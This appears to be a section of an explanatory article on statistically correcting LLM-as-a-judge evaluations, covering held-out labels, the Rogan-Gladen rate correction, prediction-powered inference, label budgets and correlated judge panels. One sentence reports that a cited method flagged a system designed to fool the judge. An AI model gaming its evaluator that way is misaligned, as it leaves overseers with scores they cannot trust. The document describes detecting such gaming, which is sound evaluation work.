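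**Hold back labeled cases.** Husain and Shankar divide the labels into three parts. The judge prompt may quote examples from the first, which holds 10–20% of them. The team uses the second to compare prompts and leaves the third alone until it has finished. The last two parts get 40–45% each. (How many labels a team needs is a statistical question for the next section.)

This advice rests on mathematics rather than on anyone's experience with judges. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 conversations, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 90% on average, by luck. Prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the team can measure it only with cases it didn't use to choose the prompt. Those cases are good for only one final check, so if the team edits the prompt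 after a disappointing score, Husain and Shankar tell it to set aside a new, untouched set for the next one.

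## What statistics can correct and what it cannot

With labeled cases kept out of prompt tuning, a team can measure how often its judge is wrong and correct the figure on its dashboard. The arithmetic is simple, but the correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and it takes more labels than many teams might expect.

### Correcting a rate with known error rates

Suppose a judge detects upset customers with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 80% of the customers who are upset and, by mistake, 5% of those who aren't. The share of all customers it flags is therefore

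$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving this for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge flags 12% of customers as upset, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In a group of 1,000 customers, about 93 are upset. The judge flags 75 of them and 45 of the other 907, for a total of 120, or 12%.

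Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models and shows when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. For the judge above, the two errors cancel out when 20% of customers are upset. The dashboard overstates the share when it is lower than that and understates it when it is higher. If the true share rose from 9.3% to 30%, the dashboard would show a rise from 12% to 27.5%.

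The formula can also give an impossible answer. If this judge flagged only 4% of customers, the corrected rate would be negative, because the judge should flag 5% even when nobody is upset. Teams usually record such a result as zero, but a negative rate may mean the error rates are out of date.

### A rise that never happened

Suppose the company launches an online game, and players write to support to report abuse from other players. They quote the insults, which the judge sometimes mistakes for the customers' own words. Its specificity falls to 0.90, while the share of upset customers stays at 9.3%. The judge now flags

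$$0.0933 \times 0.80 + 0.9067 \times 0.10 \approx 0.165$$

of customers, so the dashboard rises from 12% to about 16.5%. If the team keeps using the old specificity, its corrected figure rises from 9.3% to about 15.4%, although no more customers are upset than before. The correction makes the false rise larger, 6 points instead of 4.5, because it divides every change in the flagged rate by 0.75.

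The team cannot tell from the flagged rate alone whether customers or the judge's errors have changed, but it can find out by reading some of the flagged conversations. Before the launch, about 62% of the flags were correct. That share will have risen to about 74% if 15.4% of customers are now upset, or fallen to about 45% if the judge is raising more false alarms. Among 50 flagged conversations, the team would find roughly 37 upset customers in the first case and 23 in the second, so a sample of that size should be enough to tell the two cases apart.

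A team that is unsure of the judge's error rates can also report a range. With 12% flagged and a specificity anywhere between 0.90 and 0.95, the true rate is between 2.9% and 9.3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimation and has a version for judges whose accuracy differs between parts of the data. In the example, that would mean separate error rates for the game's players and for everyone else.

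### Adding the average difference between people and the judge

Another method skips the error rates altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of measurements with a machine-learning model's predictions for many more cases, without assuming anything about how the model works. For a judge, the estimate is its average verdict on many cases plus the average difference between people and the judge on a labeled sample:

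$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (H_k - J_k)$$

*J* is the judge's verdict and *H* is the human label, each 1 for "upset" and 0 for "not upset". *N* cases have only a verdict, and *n* have both.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 conversations as having an upset customer, and people label another 300 picked at random. They find 28 upset customers. The judge catches 22 of these, misses 6 and wrongly flags 14 other conversations. Subtracting the judge's label from the human label gives +1 for each miss, −1 for each false alarm and 0 for the remaining 280 conversations. The average difference is (6 − 14)/300, or −2.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 2.7 = 9.3%.

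The labels alone would also have given 28/300, or 9.3%, but that figure depends more on which conversations happened to be sampled. If the 300 included too many upset customers, both people and the judge would flag more conversations, so the difference between their counts would change less than the human count.

When a judge is poor, its verdicts can add more noise than they remove. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the verdicts a weight, λ:

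$$\hat{\theta}_{\lambda} = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda \,(\text{judge's rate on the other cases} - \text{judge's rate in the sample})$$

A weight of 0 uses only the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The program picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.58 in this example. According to *PPI++*, the tuned version is essentially never worse than either alternative.

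The most important condition is that the labeled sample comes at random from the same traffic as the other cases. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that every method, including using the labels alone, gave biased results when the chance of having a label depended on what the label would be. Customer surveys probably have this problem, since the customers who left ratings in Potteiger's study seemed much happier than the rest. A company with 4,000 survey ratings may therefore get a better estimate from 300 customers it chose at random and managed to reach.

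The labels must also come from data that was not used to develop the judge. Song and colleagues found that reusing a model's training data for the estimate made the intervals too narrow. The same could happen if a team reuses the conversations it used to tune its judge prompt.

### What happens when the labels are old

Researchers disagree about which of the two corrections is better. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the rate correction when the labeled cases are drawn at random from the same data. Lee and colleagues prefer the rate correction because it stays unbiased when the true rate changes after people have labeled the sample. The table applies both methods to the example, using the old labels throughout.

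| Since the labeling | True rate | Dashboard | Rate correction | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 9.3% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| More customers are upset | 30.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 24.8% |
| The judge raises more false alarms | 9.3% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 13.9% |

Both papers are right under their own assumptions. The rate correction still works when the customers change, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That is a strong assumption, because an outage that upsets more people may also make them angrier and easier to detect. If the judge's errors change, both methods need new labels. With labels from a fresh random sample, both would be right on average in all three rows.

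### How many labels to collect

The judge flagged 12% of 10,000 conversations, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. That margin accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled, and the true rate of 9.3% is well outside it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using scores from a language model. The supposed 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

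An honest interval also includes the uncertainty about the judge. For the rate correction, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\frac{1}{(s + c - 1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{N} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{n_0} + t^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}\right]$$

where *f* is the flagged rate, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The labeled sample contains *n*₁ upset customers and *n*₀ others. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (Their published interval adds small adjustments for small samples.)

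With the 300 labels from the example, the margin is 3.7 points. Only about 5% of the variance comes from the 10,000 verdicts, so judging another 10,000 conversations would barely narrow it. About 70% comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most customers aren't upset and even a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them. If the team had found 150 upset customers and 150 others to label, the margin would have widened to 4.4 points.

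The 300 labels alone would have given a margin of 3.3 points, so in this example the rate correction is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* reduces the margin to 2.5 points. The next table shows roughly how many randomly chosen labels are needed for three margins, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Margin of error | Labels alone | Rate correction | *PPI++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 360 | 440 | 200 |
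| 2 points | 810 | 990 | 450 |
| 1 point | 3,250 | 3,960 | 1,790 |

Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to make the rate correction more precise than the same number of labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The rate correction is most useful when a team already has labels from a period with a different share of upset customers and has good reason to think the judge's errors haven't changed.

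Their paper also has an example in which about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is a poor general guide because its corrected rate is exactly zero.

Measuring the judge's accuracy can take more labels than estimating the rate of upset customers. To estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 10 points, the team needs about 60 conversations with upset customers. At a base rate of 9.3%, finding that many means labeling about 660 random conversations.

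These formulas are approximations that become unreliable in small samples. In simulations by Gao et al., the standard prediction-powered test produced too many false positives when there were few labels. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative, though it detects fewer real differences.

### Comparing two versions

A team comparing two assistants might measure the judge's error rates on one and use them to correct the scores of both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can badly distort the comparison. Two judges graded how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives its estimated lead in points.

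| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rate correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rate correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| *PPI++*, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges wrongly favored Qwen, and the shared correction made the mistake two to three times as large. The corrected intervals excluded zero, so a team would have been confident in the wrong choice. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left intervals about 100 points wide. *PPI++* favored the right model but overstated that model's lead.

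The cause shows up in the denominator of the rate correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags true cases and non-cases equally often. Mistral Large had an index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. The old judge in the text-to-SQL audit also had an index of about 0.09 on the sample that exposed its faults.

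Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model, with its interval, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. A large difference between the models' indexes is a warning that a shared correction may mislead, but it can also mislead when the difference is small. On math questions, where the two models were almost equally good, the indexes did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

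A simpler check is to count how many labels would have to be wrong to erase a result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports one comparison in which a 2.3-point difference would disappear if 7 of 600 labels changed. The paper describes its 48 human-checked cases per condition as too few for a precise corrected figure.

The team can get a more precise comparison from the same number of labels by running both versions on the same questions. Gao and colleagues found that in six translation datasets, using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the prediction-powered comparison by 11% to 167% on average.

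In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test whether a correction still holds for each new system. Their method adjusts the judge's scores using a small set of more trusted and expensive grades, then checks a small sample from each new system to see whether the adjusted scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the method gives no absolute score for that system. With trusted grades for 5% of cases, it put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order and flagged a system designed to fool the judge.

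The paper reports a cost 14 times lower than using trusted grades throughout. A trusted grade cost 16 times as much as a judge's verdict, so the saving would be only about ninefold if 5% of the outputs from each of the five systems received trusted grades. The 14-fold figure probably assumes that all five shared one set of trusted grades. That kind of sharing failed in Fiedler's study, so it is essential to check each system separately.

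Such a check also needs enough labels to detect a problem. In the online game example, a fresh random sample of 100 conversations would reveal the judge's extra false alarms less than a third of the time. It would take about 400 to reveal them 80% of the time. Checking the 50 flagged conversations would test for false alarms with far fewer labels, but it would not show whether the judge had started to miss more upset customers.

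### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Statistical correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no better than the model it grades, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

The proof applies when verdicts and labels have two values, such as good or bad, and people label a random sample. The correction must be unbiased and may use only the verdicts and labels, without modeling the text. "No better" means that the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives good answers. If 90% of an assistant's replies are good, the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people on 50% to 90% of all replies.

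With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of labels saved is the square of the correlation between verdicts and labels. Dorner and colleagues show that this share can't exceed one half under their conditions, and it is often much lower.

| Judge | Correlation | Labels saved at best |
|---|---|---|
| The 200-reply example with 92% agreement | 0.48 | 23% |
| Potteiger's satisfaction judge, low rating or not | 0.35 | 12% |
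| Potteiger's satisfaction judge, score from 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 22% |
| The upset-customer judge in this section | 0.67 | 45% |

The figures for Potteiger's judge use customers' ratings as the labels, on the assumption that the company can get ratings from a random sample of customers.

Without any labels, a judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 others, and model B gets those 80 right plus 10 others. The judge agrees with A on 95 answers, including 15 that both get wrong, and with B on only 90, so it gives A the higher score even though B is better.

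A team can save more than half of the labels if the judge is clearly better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the most the team can save rises to three quarters. Such a gap is plausible when checking an answer is easier than writing one, for example when the judge is given the returns policy and checks whether a reply states the right deadline. In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the strongest models of the time graded a much weaker one.

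### Why nine judges can be worth two

If judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among nine of them would be far more reliable than a single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real judges fall short of this. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority verdict of 100 people.

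The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were almost as closely correlated as those of models from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation between their errors.

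The task may exaggerate the problem, since people disagreed about many of the pairs and some "errors" may be defensible answers. But RewardBench, which has clearer right answers, gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes. A panel can still help a team that has no labels and doesn't know which judge is best. On the sentence pairs, the panel was about 4 points more accurate than a judge picked at random, which would average about 68%.

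Kohli also tried other ways of combining the judges' votes, including weighting them by accuracy, but none closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, explain why more elaborate combinations can fail. Seven yes/no judges can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, so a team with 300 labels has about two per pattern on average, too few to learn what each pattern means. Giving each judge a weight requires estimating only about seven numbers.

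Simple combinations had a lower error than a full table of patterns in 16 of 20 comparisons on four real datasets, and the difference was clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. A support team might see a small version of this if disagreement between two judges, in either direction, were a sign of trouble, because no set of weights can capture that. Zhu and colleagues recommend adding a judge or a more complex rule only if it improves results on labeled cases the team has set aside.

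### Letting the judge decide only the clear cases

A judge can also handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people, as the text-to-SQL team did when its judges disagreed. According to Kohli, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) uses one model's confidence to decide when to send a case to a person, with provable guarantees. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also lets a judge abstain from choosing between two answers.

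To get such a guarantee, a team sets a confidence threshold and has people label a random sample of the verdicts above it. If they find no mistakes in 60 verdicts, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 5%. Trying many thresholds and picking the best weakens the guarantee unless the calculation allows for it. The guarantee covers the average error rate across all confident verdicts on similar traffic, so it may not hold for a particular group, such as customers who write in an unusual dialect.

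Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain can bias an evaluation. If the judge is confident mainly about easy conversations, an assistant's pass rate on those will be higher than its overall pass rate. The team should include people's verdicts on the other conversations when it calculates the overall rate.

The method also needs a useful measure of confidence. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, but only 15 when it had a detailed description, even though its predictions were then almost perfect. Sending the low-confidence cases to people would have been no better than choosing cases at random.

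A judge can be uncertain because it lacks information, such as the meaning of a new slang term, or because people themselves disagree, as they might about how to label "fine, whatever." More labels can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. Lail uses existing labels to estimate the two separately and sends people the cases where the judge lacks information.

On 3,113 sentence pairs with many human labels each, this removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when cases were chosen by total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest labels removed 14.3, and the difference from 15.0 is too small to matter. A support team could start with that simpler rule and send human reviewers the kinds of conversation that have the fewest human labels.

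### Labels of the wrong target

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the upset-customer example, people read the transcripts and found that 9.3% of customers seemed upset. Some customers may have been upset without showing it. More transcript labels would narrow the interval around 9.3%, but they would not bring the estimate closer to the share who were really upset.

Suppose the team also phones 300 randomly chosen customers, all of whom answer, and 54 say that they were upset. The judge had flagged 36 of the 300. The average difference between the customers and the judge is +6 points, so the prediction-powered estimate is 12 + 6 = 18%. With the readers' labels, the same judge verdicts gave 9.3%. Both calculations are correct, but the 18% estimates how many customers say they were upset, while the 9.3% estimates how many seem upset to a reader.
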